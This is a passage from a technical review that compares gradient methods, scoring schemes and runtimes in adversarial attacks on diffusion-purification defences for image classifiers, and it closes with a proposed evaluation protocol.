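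It is less clear why the adjoint gradient weakens the attack so much. DiffPure's usual steps are a tenth as long as those of the ten-step version, which should greatly reduce the discretisation error, but the adjoint gradient also did badly with these shorter steps. This result, like Nie and colleagues' test with smaller steps, suggests that discretisation error isn't the whole problem. The backward solve may magnify errors as it retraces the denoising, or the adjoint code may have a separate fault.

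Poor gradients can also lead to wrong conclusions about how to design a defence. Lee and Kim tested GDMP, the guided purifier, with two kinds of guidance and with none:

| Guidance in GDMP | Robust accuracy under BPDA (%) | Robust accuracy under surrogate gradients (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.23 | 38.44 |
| Mean squared error | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | 74.02 | 6.88 |

The stronger attack shows that guidance does serious harm, although it appears to make hardly any difference under BPDA. The same happened with SODEF, the defence built on a neural differential equation. The underlying classifier had 53.69% robust accuracy on its own. Adding SODEF lowered this to 49.28% under full gradients, but appeared to raise it to 57.76% under adjoint gradients.

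The attack algorithm also matters. In Lee and Kim's tests, PGD reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.84% and AutoAttack only to 63.60%. Du and colleagues found almost no difference between PGD and APGD, the version of PGD with adaptive step sizes that AutoAttack uses. These findings may differ because of which image the attack keeps. If an attack stops at the first misclassification, that error may result from a lucky noise draw, and the defence may classify the same image correctly on the next run. Du and colleagues instead kept the image with the highest loss, and in the example they plot, the loss later rose far above its value at the first misclassification.

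### Five gradients against DiffPure

In 2026, Du and colleagues compared more gradient methods, using 20 EOT samples per update. They saved each attacked image, then tested it once with a single purification and once by averaging the classifier's outputs over 50 purifications. Clean accuracy in the table is also an average over 50 purifications.

| Gradient | Images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, 1 run (%) | Robust accuracy, 50 runs (%) |
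|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, with PGD | 510 | 93.33 | 43.53 | 41.76 |
| Full, with APGD | 510 | 93.33 | 45.69 | 42.75 |
| Surrogate process | 510 | 87.06 | 50.39 | 50.59 |
| Purification DiffAttack | 510 | 93.33 | 55.49 | 61.57 |
| BPDA | 510 | 93.72 | 80.39 | 86.08 |
| Adjoint | 100 (as stated) | 93.33 | 88.33 | 91.67 |

The full gradient gives the strongest attack, but two of the rows are hard to compare with the rest. Clean accuracy is a property of the defence, so it should be about the same in every row. It is 6 points lower in the surrogate row, which Du and colleagues attribute to the coarser denoising. This suggests that they tested the surrogate attack on a coarser purifier than they used for the other attacks. If so, the attacker had the full gradient of that purifier, and the 50.59% was measured on a different defence.

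The percentages in the adjoint row, such as 91.67 and 88.33, can't come from the stated 100 images. All three fit 60 images, of which the defence would have classified 56 correctly without an attack and 55 with one. The attack would then have fooled only one extra image, which makes it much weaker than the adjoint attacks of 2022 and 2023. The adjoint gradient also did worse than BPDA here, whereas it did better in Lee and Kim's tests (74.38% against 81.45%). The adjoint gradient is clearly poor, but probably not as poor as the 91.67% result implies.

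Robust accuracy measured on about 60 images is imprecise. In a separate test of how much results vary between runs, Du and colleagues attacked DiffPure on a fixed set of 60 images. Robust accuracy with 50 purifications averaged 56.67% over three trials, about 15 points higher than on the 510 images. The 46.88% that Kang and colleagues reported for purification DiffAttack may be similarly imprecise. All six of their CIFAR-10 results for that attack on DiffPure are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that they used 64 images, and the standard error for a sample of that size is about 6 points.

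Different groups get similar results for at least BPDA and the full gradient. *ADBM* measured robust accuracy of 81.40% under BPDA and 45.83% under a checkpointed full gradient, close to the one-run figures in the table. BPDA's identity approximation therefore leaves robust accuracy about 35 points higher than the full gradient does.

### One run, a majority or the worst case

DiffPure is random, so an attacked image has a probability of being classified correctly rather than a fixed label. Studies turn this probability into a score in three main ways:

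- Single-run scoring purifies the final image once and checks the label.
- Majority-vote scoring purifies it several times and takes the most common label. Averaging the classifier's outputs, as Du and colleagues do, has a similar effect.
- Worst-case scoring counts the attack as successful if any of several purified copies is misclassified.

If the defence labels an attacked image correctly in 90% of runs, the image has a 90% chance of counting as robust when it is scored on one run, and a 35% chance when ten runs must all be correct. It is almost certain to count as robust when it is scored by a majority vote of ten runs.

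Averaging over more runs also makes a weak attack look weaker and a strong one slightly stronger. The defence still classifies most images correctly in most runs after a weak attack, so averaging removes the occasional errors, while after a strong attack averaging removes the occasional correct answers. In Du and colleagues' table, the gap between purification DiffAttack and the full gradient with APGD grows from 9.8 points with one run to 18.8 points with 50. The attacked images are the same in both cases, so about half of the larger gap comes from averaging over more runs.

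Kassis and colleagues report both majority-vote and worst-case results, using 256 images, a larger WideResNet-70-16 classifier and ten purifications. In their worst-case test, they purify ten copies of the image at every attack update and stop as soon as one is misclassified. With up to 100 updates, an image may have to be classified correctly after 1,000 purifications, and an image misclassified in only 1% of runs would almost certainly be misclassified at least once.

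The reported clean accuracy of 89.06% comes from a single purification per image, so it is not a fair baseline for worst-case scores, which use 1,000. A better control would also purify each unaltered image 1,000 times. Without it, we can't tell how much of a low worst-case score is due to the attack.

### When a "full" gradient does worse than BPDA

Kassis and colleagues set their own results beside figures from the DiffHammer paper. DiffHammer's code contains the gradient faults that they found and corrected.

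| Attack on DiffPure | Worst case, DiffHammer's figures (%) | Worst case, corrected gradients (%) | Majority vote, corrected gradients (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, full gradient | 36.91 | 17.19 | 39.45 |
| Purification DiffAttack | 33.79 | 15.63 | 39.45 |
| DiffHammer | 22.66 | 10.16 | 38.28 |

With BPDA, Kassis and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 32.81% in the worst case and 72.27% by majority vote. In the worst-case test, DiffHammer's supposedly full gradient thus made a weaker attack than BPDA's crude identity approximation. The same happened on GDMP, where robust accuracy was 31.05% under the faulty full gradient and 27.73% under BPDA.

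These two comparisons are not very precise. The 36.91% comes from PGD, while BPDA and the corrected full gradient used AutoAttack, and a difference of 4 points could be due to chance with a few hundred images. The fall from 36.91% to 17.19% also reflects a change of algorithm as well as a change of gradient. But the other two attacks in the table also became much stronger when Kassis and colleagues rebuilt them, so the faults probably mattered.

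A better-matched test supports this. An earlier attack by Liu and colleagues also used checkpointed full gradients, purified each final image 20 times and counted any misclassification as a success. When Kassis and colleagues repeated the test with their own gradient code, robust accuracy fell from 56.25% to 30.86% for DiffPure and from 40.97% to 10.55% for GDMP. Because the scoring was the same, implementation errors seem able to weaken a "full" gradient attack by 25 to 30 points, nearly as much as switching to BPDA does.

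Worst-case scoring also greatly understates BPDA's weakness. BPDA trails the corrected full gradient by 16 points in the worst case and by 33 points under majority vote. A poor gradient may be enough to make an image fail in at least one of many runs, but a better gradient is needed to make it fail in most of them.

Robust accuracy fell most for MimicDiffusion, the purifier that uses the input only as guidance. Its developers had reported 92.67% with WideResNet-28-10. When Kassis and colleagues included the missing guidance gradients and used 128 purifications for both EOT and scoring, robust accuracy was 2.73% in the worst case and 25.78% by majority vote. Worst-case scoring therefore accounts for about 23 of the 90 points lost. The other 67 remain under majority vote, which is much closer to how the developers measured robustness. Some of those 67 may be due to the larger number of EOT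 samples or other changes to the attack, but restoring a gradient that had been lost entirely is an obvious reason for the attack to become stronger.

Majority-vote figures also depend on the kind of change the attacker may make. Kassis and colleagues replaced the pixel limit with an LPIPS limit of 0.05 and passed the perturbed image through learned blurring filters, which spread each change over neighbouring pixels. Smooth changes survive the added noise better. With full gradients in both attacks and a majority vote of 128, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 47.72% against the pixel-limited attack and 3.13% against the LPIPS-limited attack.

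### How many EOT samples are enough

More EOT samples make the averaged gradient less noisy, but the benefit to the attack seems to level off early. When *ADBM* doubled the number of samples from 20 to 40, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell only from 45.83% to 45.64%. Doubling the number of PGD updates from 200 to 400 gave 46.16%. Both changes are smaller than the variation between repeated attacks, which is about 1.3 points.

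When Kassis and colleagues used 128 samples instead of 10, DiffPure's majority-vote robust accuracy rose from 39.45% to 47.72%. This doesn't necessarily mean that more samples weaken the attack, because they also increased the number of votes, which makes the defence harder to fool. The worst-case figure hardly changed, rising from 17.19% to 17.58%.

### Whether long chains spoil the gradient

Kang and colleagues attribute DiffPure's apparent robustness partly to vanishing or exploding gradients in such a deep computation. The loss they add at intermediate steps to counter this is called the deviated-reconstruction loss:

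$$\max\; L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[w(t)\,d(z_t, z'_t)\right]$$

Here $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the classification loss, $z_t$ is the state at noise level $t$ when the defence adds noise, $z'_t$ is the state at the same level during denoising, $d$ is a distance, and $w(t)$ and $\lambda$ are weights. The attack pushes the two states apart so that the purifier fails to reconstruct the input. Spreading the distance loss over all noise levels worked better than adding it only near the start or the end. Kang and colleagues say that the distance loss does not repair the gradient of the classification loss.

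With this attack, they reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy from the published 70.64% to 46.88%. But when Kassis and colleagues rebuilt the attack with corrected gradients, the extra loss did little to strengthen it. On DiffPure, robust accuracy under majority vote was 39.45% with or without the extra loss. On GDMP, the extra loss lowered robust accuracy from 16.80% to 14.45%, a difference of six images. On ImageNet, with a DeiT-S classifier and a limit of 4 levels per pixel, it weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy from 32.81% to 42.21%.

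The adjoint method makes the gradient approximate, whereas the extra loss does not. Du and colleagues and Kassis and colleagues both report that purification DiffAttack uses the adjoint method against DiffPure. If they are right, the drop from 70.64% to 46.88% can't be due to checkpointing, but it might be due to the extra loss. A gradient that starts at an intermediate state passes back through fewer steps, so the adjoint method has less chance to build up errors. The extra loss would then help when the gradient is inaccurate but add almost nothing when it is accurate, which fits the results on CIFAR-10. Kang and colleagues also kept optimising images that the classifier already got wrong, which may have helped for the same reason that it helps to keep the image with the highest loss.

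But the adjoint method can't explain every weak result. Du and colleagues also tested a DDPM purifier, and purification DiffAttack does not use the adjoint method against that kind of purifier. Averaged over 50 purifications, robust accuracy was 67.65% under purification DiffAttack and 35.29% under APGD with their own full gradient. Since the extra loss makes so little difference in the rebuilt attack on CIFAR-10, implementation faults are a more likely cause of most of this 32-point gap. Du and colleagues report finding and fixing such faults, but they did not measure the faults' effect separately.

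Their attack on an energy-based purifier is further evidence that depth alone does not spoil the gradient. This purifier takes 1,500 small steps, 15 times as many as DiffPure, yet its robust accuracy was 6.08% under the full gradient, compared with 49.80% under BPDA.

Du and colleagues had to change the purifier to get this result, though. The original network uses leaky ReLU, an activation function made of two straight lines. Each purification step moves the image along the slope of the network's energy function, and with leaky ReLU this slope is constant within small regions. The derivative of the slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the derivative of the whole step is the identity. The full gradient is then exactly BPDA's gradient, which is correct but contains no information about how the purifier responds to larger changes. The original purifier kept 53.5% robust accuracy.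 Du and colleagues trained a new version with a smooth activation function, and the 6.08% applies only to that version.

Kassis and colleagues explain their results with a theorem that a full-gradient attack steers the entire denoising process towards misclassified images. Their argument is essentially that averaging gradients over purification runs estimates the gradient of the expected loss through the whole purifier. This is a good reason to expect the ordinary classification loss to be enough, but it doesn't prove that the attack will succeed; the evidence for that comes from experiments.

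### How much the surrogate process gives away

Of the approximations tested on DiffPure, a surrogate process comes closest to the full gradient. The table compares robust accuracy under the two gradients:

| Comparison | Surrogate (%) | Full (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim, deterministic sampler | 36.41 | 35.96 | 0.5 |
| Kassis and colleagues, single run | 46.84 | 48.05 | −1.2 |
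| Kassis and colleagues, majority of ten | 43.75 | 39.45 | 4.3 |
| *ADBM* | 51.13 | 45.83 | 5.3 |
| Du and colleagues, 50 runs | 50.59 | 41.76 | 8.8 |

In the single-run comparison, the attack with the surrogate gradient is slightly stronger than the one with the full gradient, based on the mean of 46.84% that Lee and Kim reported for the surrogate. Kassis and colleagues cite that result as 48.28%, which is the mean plus the standard deviation of 1.44 and would make the full gradient slightly stronger. The surrogate attack had 200 updates and the full-gradient attack only 10, so the comparison doesn't show that the surrogate gradient is better.

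The majority-vote comparison is more reliable because Kassis and colleagues ran both attacks themselves, with the same classifier and number of votes. The difference of 4.3 points corresponds to 11 of 256 images. The surrogate result in the *ADBM* comparison also comes from Lee and Kim, and in the last row, which has the largest difference, the two attacks may have been run against different purifiers. About 4 or 5 points therefore seems a reasonable estimate of how much approximate gradients weaken an attack on DiffPure's usual random sampler.

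This holds only if the surrogate isn't too coarse. In Lee and Kim's tests on the random sampler, robust accuracy was 46.84% with 20 surrogate steps, 50.12% with 10 and 62.93% with 4. On the deterministic sampler, a 4-step surrogate was nearly as good as the full gradient.

Clean-accuracy figures from *ADBM* suggest why. When the purifier itself used only 5 steps, the classifier recognised 68.75% of clean images after random DDPM sampling and 92.38% after deterministic DDIM sampling. With 2 steps, the figures were 29.10% and 91.79%. A very coarse random sampler damages images so badly that the classifier often gets them wrong even without an attack. A gradient computed through that sampler then describes how to fool the classifier on damaged images that the real defence never produces.

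## How long does one image take, and what makes a comparison fair?

Published times for attacks that run a diffusion sampler range from about ten seconds to several hours per image. Much of this range comes from differences in how many times the attacks run the sampler and how many steps it takes. An attack on a random purifier runs a sampler with many steps thousands of times, while an attack that only generates an image may run one with few steps twenty times. The times also depend on the hardware, the batch size and what was timed, so most of them don't show which gradient method is faster.

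### Measured times

| Attack | Setting | Hardware | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEFA, full gradient | DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | not named | 18 minutes |
| Adjoint method | DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | same as MEFA | 23 minutes |
| Surrogate process | DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | same as MEFA | 4 minutes |
| DiffBreak, full gradient | CIFAR-10, 10 EOT samples | A100, 40 GB | 28 minutes (calculated) |
| DiffBreak, full gradient | ImageNet, 16 EOT samples | A100, 40 GB | 4.2 hours (calculated) |
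| ACA | no defence | A100 | 125.33 seconds |
| SCA | no defence | A100 | 9.85 seconds |

MEFA is the attack by Du and colleagues, and DiffBreak is the toolkit by Kassis and colleagues. The DiffBreak totals are the measured time for one update multiplied by 100 updates.

The first three rows are the most useful because Du and colleagues timed all three attacks on the same hardware. They don't name the GPU, but they ran their other CIFAR-10 experiments on RTX A2000 cards with 12 GB of memory. With the same number of steps, checkpointing and the adjoint method need the same network calls, so the adjoint method's extra five minutes probably come from its code or its batch size. Du and colleagues ran it in its developers' original pipeline and expect a larger batch to speed it up slightly.

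The surrogate process was 4.5 times as fast as the full gradient. If a backward pass takes as long as two forward passes, a 20-step surrogate with ordinary backpropagation should be 6.7 times as fast, and a 10-step surrogate 13 times as fast. Du and colleagues don't say how many steps the surrogate used or whether this attack made the same 100 updates as theirs.

The same paper also reports that a full experiment on DiffPure took 9 days, or 25 minutes for each of the 510 images, which doesn't match the 18 minutes. The experiment on the energy-based purifier took 4.5 days, or 12.7 minutes per image, which agrees with the 13 minutes that Du and colleagues state. Each of their workstations had three GPUs, but they don't say how many GPUs each experiment used. If it used all three, the GPU time per image is three times the elapsed time.

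"Time per image" can mean how long one image takes from start to finish, or a batch's total time divided by its number of images. On an A100, Kassis and colleagues purified one copy of a CIFAR-10 image in 5.29 seconds, 10 copies in 6.54 seconds and 128 copies in 26.53 seconds. The time per copy fell by a factor of about 25, presumably because a single small image leaves most of the GPU idle. The time per copy for computing gradients fell from about 17 seconds to 0.41, a factor of 41. The gradient methods in Du and colleagues' test differ from one another by much smaller factors.

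Batching may also explain why MEFA appears faster than DiffBreak in the table, although MEFA uses twice as many EOT samples and probably ran on a slower card. Du and colleagues may have processed several images at once.

ImageNet attacks on a purifier take much longer. An attack that failed on all 256 of Kassis and colleagues' test images would take about 44 days on one A100. Their attack stops on each image at the first success. This saves time but complicates comparisons, because a stronger attack has a lower average time per image even if each of its updates takes just as long.

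For attacks that only generate a picture, Pan and colleagues, who developed SCA, report that it takes 9.85 seconds per image and is about 12 times as fast as ACA. Their ACA time matches the total in the original ACA paper, so they may have copied it instead of timing both attacks on one machine. Nearly half of ACA's time goes into preparing the latent. SCA's preparation includes a caption from a large multimodal model, and it's unclear whether the 9.85 seconds include generating it. SCA also takes fewer denoising steps and estimates its gradient differently, so the speed-up can't be attributed to the gradient estimate alone. In Pan and colleagues' table, older attacks that change colours, textures or shapes took between 0.41 and 19.25 seconds, so SCA is within their range.

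The table doesn't include a running time for latent DiffAttack. Pan and colleagues, a separate group, include it in their IDATA experiments but give no running times for any attack.

Roy and colleagues describe their attack, TAIGen, as ten times faster than existing diffusion-based attacks, but that ratio depends heavily on the baseline. An attack ten times as fast as ACA would take 12.5 seconds and still be slower than SCA.

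Preparation can also include training. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called APA. It first trains a small set of extra weights on each photograph, so that the sampler still reproduces the picture when the latent changes slightly. Then it attacks the noisiest latent. A fair time per image has to include the training, because it is repeated for every photograph.

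Retesting a saved attacked image is much faster than repeating the attack. Du and colleagues needed 27 seconds to retest one against the energy-based purifier, compared with 13 minutes for an evaluation that repeats the attack. Researchers can therefore change the number of purifications used for scoring without rerunning the attack. Retesting doesn't measure how much a second attack on the same image would differ from the first.

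### Counting network calls

Unlike a time in seconds, a count of network calls doesn't depend on the GPU. The number of forward calls before recomputation is the product of updates, EOT samples, denoising steps and calls per step:

| Attack | Forward calls before recomputation | With recomputation | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEFA on DiffPure | 100 × 20 × 100 × 1 = 200,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 |
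| DiffBreak, ten-update test | 10 × 128 × 100 × 1 = 128,000 | 256,000 | 128,000 |
| Lee and Kim's 20-step surrogate | 200 × 20 × 20 × 1 = 80,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| ScoreAdv | 3 × 1 × 1,000 × 2 = 6,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| ACA | 10 × 1 × 50 × 2 = 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| IDATA | 20 × 1 × 20 × 2 = 800 | at least 1,600 | 800 |
| TAIGen, five injections | 100 + 5 = 105 | 105 | 0 |

For ScoreAdv, the first factor is the number of rounds. The counts leave out preparation, such as converting the photograph to noise. TAIGen's published algorithm calls the network once at each sampling step and once more at each injection, so a 100-step sampler with five injections needs 105 calls.

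Which attack has the larger budget can depend on whether the comparison counts updates or computation. The surrogate attack made 20 times as many updates as the ten-update DiffBreak attack, and robust accuracy on DiffPure was almost the same. But if a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, the surrogate attack used the equivalent of 240,000 forward calls and the DiffBreak attack used 512,000. The DiffBreak total could be higher because DiffBreak here ran AutoAttack, which combines several attacks.

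Network calls also differ in how long they take. MEFA's 18 minutes come to 5.4 milliseconds per denoising step per EOT sample, including recomputation and the backward pass. ACA's attack phase takes roughly 65 milliseconds per forward call, mainly because Stable Diffusion's network is much larger than a CIFAR-10 purifier. Not counting recomputation, MEFA makes 200 times as many forward calls as ACA but takes only about 17 times as long. Call counts are therefore a good way to compare attacks that use the same denoising network, while times are useful only for comparing attacks run on the same GPU.

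An attack may not need all its updates. In an example that Du and colleagues plot, the loss levels off after about 20 of the 100 updates. If most images behaved this way, the attack could achieve nearly the same result in under 4 minutes instead of 18.

### What IDATA's main table compares

Pan and colleagues compare IDATA with eight other attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table shows seven of the nine attacks, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate classifier. The three columns for types of target network show averages calculated from the published success rates.

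| Attack | Success on ResNet-50 (%) | Four convolutional networks (%) | Four transformers (%) | Two MLP-Mixers (%) | All ten targets (%) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI-FGSM | 100 | 60.8 | 19.9 | 41.0 | 40.5 | 0.143 |
| PI-FGSM | 100 | 63.6 | 31.6 | 53.0 | 48.7 | 0.136 |
| VENOM | 100 | 47.7 | 66.2 | 50.5 | 55.6 | 0.169 |
| ACA | 88.0 | 65.4 | 55.5 | 60.6 | 60.5 | 0.378 |
| Latent DiffAttack | 96.8 | 70.2 | 53.2 | 57.5 | 60.9 | 0.137 |
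| DiffAdvMAP | 100 | 72.4 | 52.3 | 55.0 | 60.9 | 0.136 |
| IDATA | 97.7 | 73.2 | 55.0 | 57.2 | 62.7 | 0.133 |

DI-FGSM and PI-FGSM change pixels directly, and the other five attacks use diffusion models. Every misclassified image counts as a success, including the 11% that the ten targets get wrong on average without an attack.

ACA and IDATA are only 2.2 points apart on average, but ACA's images have nearly three times the LPIPS. The attacks also differ in most other settings, because Pan and colleagues ran each baseline with its own defaults:

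| Setting | ACA | IDATA |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | skip gradient | full gradient |
| Sampler | DDIM | two coupled copies |
| Denoising steps | 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Updates | 10 | 20 |
| Stable Diffusion version | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Prompt | generated caption | name of the true class |
| Guidance scale | 7.5 | 1 |
| Penalty on visible change | squared distance | LPIPS |

ACA and IDATA can change the latent by nearly the same amount. ACA limits the change to 0.1 per entry. IDATA moves each coarse wavelet coefficient by at most 0.01 in each of 20 updates, or 0.2 in total. With the usual scaling of its wavelet transform, this changes each latent entry by at most 0.1. The visible changes still differ greatly, probably because ACA starts from a much noisier latent and uses stronger guidance.

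The LPIPS mismatch probably helps ACA, since an attack that can change a picture more has more ways to fool a classifier. At equal LPIPS, IDATA's lead might well be larger. But IDATA minimises LPIPS as part of its loss, so it should do better on that measure than on one it doesn't optimise. FID gives some independent support for the LPIPS difference, with scores of 57.8 for the untouched photographs, 59.8 for IDATA's images and 76.6 for ACA's.

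Tuning favours IDATA. Pan and colleagues tested several values each for its chain length, step size, loss weight, mixing weight and guidance scale before choosing the settings, and they don't mention using a separate set of images for these tests. Tuning the baselines for the same LPIPS limit might have improved them too.

The choice of target classifiers also affects the ranking. IDATA beats ACA by 7.8 points on the convolutional networks but trails it slightly on the transformers and by more than 3 points on the MLP-Mixers. On transformers alone, VENOM would come first by more than 10 points. With Mixer-B as the surrogate, IDATA leads ACA by 1.4 points on average, but excluding Mixer-L, a larger version of the surrogate, removes the lead.

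The choice of surrogate affects success even more than the choice of attack. IDATA's average success rate is 65.0% when the surrogate is Swin-B, a transformer, and 37.6% when it is Inception-v3. The second figure is a corrected average. Pan and colleagues print 43.0% in a column that is supposed to exclude the surrogate, but their averages for Inception-v3 match the individual results only if the surrogate is included. After the correction, IDATA still ranks first, 0.9 points ahead of ACA.

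Latent DiffAttack and DiffAdvMAP are better matches for IDATA because their LPIPS is almost the same. IDATA beats both by 1.8 points with ResNet-50. For a single target, the standard error of a success rate near 60% on 1,000 images is about 1.5 points. Averaging over ten targets reduces this error, but by less than it would if each target had its own images. Even if the lead over latent DiffAttack is real, a more accurate gradient is unlikely to be the reason, because latent DiffAttack also uses the full gradient of the steps it runs. IDATA has a longer chain, starts from a noisier latent and restricts its changes to coarse structure, and any of these could explain the lead.

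Numbers from different papers aren't necessarily comparable either, even when the attack and measure have the same names. ACA's average LPIPS is 0.378 in this table but 0.597 in the comparison by Pan and colleagues that introduced SCA. LPIPS comes in versions built on different networks, and neither group names the version it used. The image sizes may also differ. DiffPure lowered latent DiffAttack's success by 34.1 points in Huang and Tang's test with ResNet-50, but by 13.9 points in IDATA's test with Mixer-B.

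### Isolating the gradient

APA comes close to a controlled test of the gradient because Jiang and colleagues built one version with the skip gradient and another that uses checkpointing to get the full gradient. Both versions use the same sampler, trained weights, loss and limit on the latent. Both also take signed steps, so the length of the gradient doesn't affect the step.

With the same number of updates, the checkpointed version would still use more computation than the skip gradient. For each denoising step in an update, the skip gradient needs the equivalent of one forward pass through the network, while checkpointing needs three or four. A fair test would therefore also include a run in which the skip gradient gets three or four times as many updates.

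The other settings need similar tests, such as varying the chain length at a fixed starting noise level. For an invertible sampler such as IDATA's, researchers can compute the full gradient twice, once by rebuilding the states and once by checkpointing. A difference in attack success would suggest rounding error. Comparing checkpointed DDIM with the checkpointed coupled sampler would show the effect of the sampler.

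### Why better gradients may not transfer better

ACA has the lowest success rate on ResNet-50 of the seven attacks in the table, but on the ten other classifiers it beats three attacks that fooled ResNet-50 every time. The attacks differ in too many ways for this to show that the skip gradient helps transfer, although a less accurate gradient can transfer better.

Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss and $g_t$ the gradient of the target's loss, both with respect to the latent. A small change $d$ raises the two losses by about

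$$g_s\cdot d \qquad\text{and}\qquad g_t\cdot d$$

Among changes of a fixed length, one in the direction of $g_s$ raises the surrogate's loss the most, but it raises the target's loss the most only if $g_t$ points in the same direction.

Suppose both classifiers respond to the first of two directions and only the surrogate responds to the second, so that the surrogate's gradient is $g_s = (1, 3)$ and the target's is $g_t = (1, 0)$. A step of length 1 along the exact surrogate gradient raises the surrogate's loss by 3.16 and the target's by 0.32. If an approximation returns $(1, 1)$ instead, a step of the same length raises the surrogate's loss by 2.83, about a tenth less, and the target's by 0.71, more than twice as much.

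The approximation helps here because it happens to remove some of the gradient component that is specific to the surrogate. If it had returned (0, 3), the target's loss would not have risen. Skip gradients and coarse samplers don't use information about which directions the two classifiers share, so their errors can raise or lower transfer success. Researchers therefore have to check a gradient's accuracy directly and test separately whether it transfers to other classifiers.

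The success rate on the surrogate is also a coarse measure of gradient quality when most attacks reach nearly 100%. The number of updates before the first success, or the surrogate's loss after a fixed number of updates, would distinguish the attacks better.

### A protocol

A comparison of gradient methods should control or report the following:

1. Use the same images, classifiers and sampler for every method, and change only the backward pass. For a purification defence, score all attacked images with the defender's own purifier.
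2. Check each gradient against ordinary backpropagation on a short chain, with fixed noise. Include some attacked images, since an attack can push the sampler into states that clean images never reach.
3. Tune the step size separately for each method, with the same number of trials, on images that the final test leaves out.
4. Save the image after set numbers of updates, and plot success against both network calls and seconds on one GPU.
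5. Repeat the test at several limits on visible change, and name the LPIPS network and image size.
6. Report peak memory together with the GPU, batch size and numerical precision. Give preparation time separately.
7. Repeat the attack with new random seeds if the defence is random, and publish the outcome for each image.

Items 4 and 5 amount to measuring a success curve. For $n$ images, let

$$S(C,\ell) = \frac{\text{images that fool the target within cost } C \text{ and with LPIPS at most } \ell}{n}$$

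The computation $C$ can be measured in seconds, or as forward calls plus $r$ times the number of backward passes, where $r$ is the measured time of a backward pass divided by that of a forward pass. Counting an image as a success only if it meets the LPIPS limit is stricter than limiting the average, which lets an attack make large changes to difficult images and small changes to easy ones. A method that succeeds more often at every $C$ and every LPIPS limit is better on that test. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much time and visible change the attacker can accept.

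Publishing the outcome for each image makes small differences easier to judge. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the first attack fools, and $c$ the number that only the second one fools. The images on which both succeed or both fail don't help to separate the attacks, so a standard test uses

$$\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

Values above about 2 would be unusual if the attacks were equally strong. In Kassis and colleagues' majority-vote test, the full gradient fooled 11 more of the 256 images than the surrogate process did. The two robust accuracies alone don't determine $b$ and $c$. The counts could be $b = 11$ and $c = 0$, which gives 3.3 and is strong evidence of a difference, or $b = 41$ and $c = 30$, which gives 1.3 and could easily be chance.

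Repeating an attack on a random defence takes a lot of computation, and Kassis and colleagues give this as their reason for not reporting error bars. A smaller repeated test is still useful. In three trials on the same 60 images, Du and colleagues found a standard deviation of 5.4 points when they purified each attacked image once, and 1.7 points when they averaged over 50 purifications. More purifications make each label more reliable, but these figures don't include the error from choosing only 60 images. That error is about 6 points, and reducing it requires testing more images.

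### Two papers against the protocol

The table applies the protocol to Du and colleagues' comparison of gradients on DiffPure and to IDATA's main comparison.

| Entry | MEFA | IDATA |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 510 for most attacks, 100 stated for the adjoint method | same 1,000 |
| Classifiers | same | same |
| Sampler | apparently coarser for the surrogate process | each diffusion attack uses its own |
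| Gradient check | agreement to between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷, without attacks | missing |
| Separate tuning images | missing | missing |
| Success at equal network calls | missing | missing |
| Success at equal time | missing, but times given for three methods | missing, with no times |
| Equal visible change | same pixel limit | missing, average LPIPS from 0.128 to 0.390 |
| Peak memory | only for the energy-based purifier | 13.1 GB |
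| Batch size and precision | missing for the timings | missing |
| Repeated attacks | three trials on 60 images, full gradient only | missing |

Repeated attacks matter less for IDATA because its sampler adds no random noise. They would still be useful in its tests against purification defences, which are themselves random.

The most valuable result missing from MEFA is the surrogate attack's robust accuracy against the 100-step purifier used in the other tests. The reported 50.59% seems to come from a coarser purifier. If Du and colleagues kept the 510 attacked images, they could run each one through the 100-step purifier 50 times, which would take less than four hours on one A100 at the speed Kassis and colleagues measured. The result could then be compared with the full gradient's 41.76% on the same defence. Running the surrogate attack for 18 minutes per image instead of 4 would show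 whether more updates or EOT samples could close the remaining gap.

To make IDATA's comparison fair, Pan and colleagues would need to run more attacks. The most informative would be plain DDIM with checkpointing, using IDATA's 20 steps, 20 updates, loss and restriction to coarse structure. If it matched IDATA's success rate and LPIPS, attackers could get equivalent results with about half as many forward calls. Pan and colleagues could also run ACA with smaller limits on changes to the latent until its average LPIPS fell to 0.133. If its success rate dropped well below 60.5%, much of its current success would be due to the extra visible change. If ACA couldn't reach 0.133 even with a very small limit, the cause would be its reconstruction of the photograph rather than its gradient.
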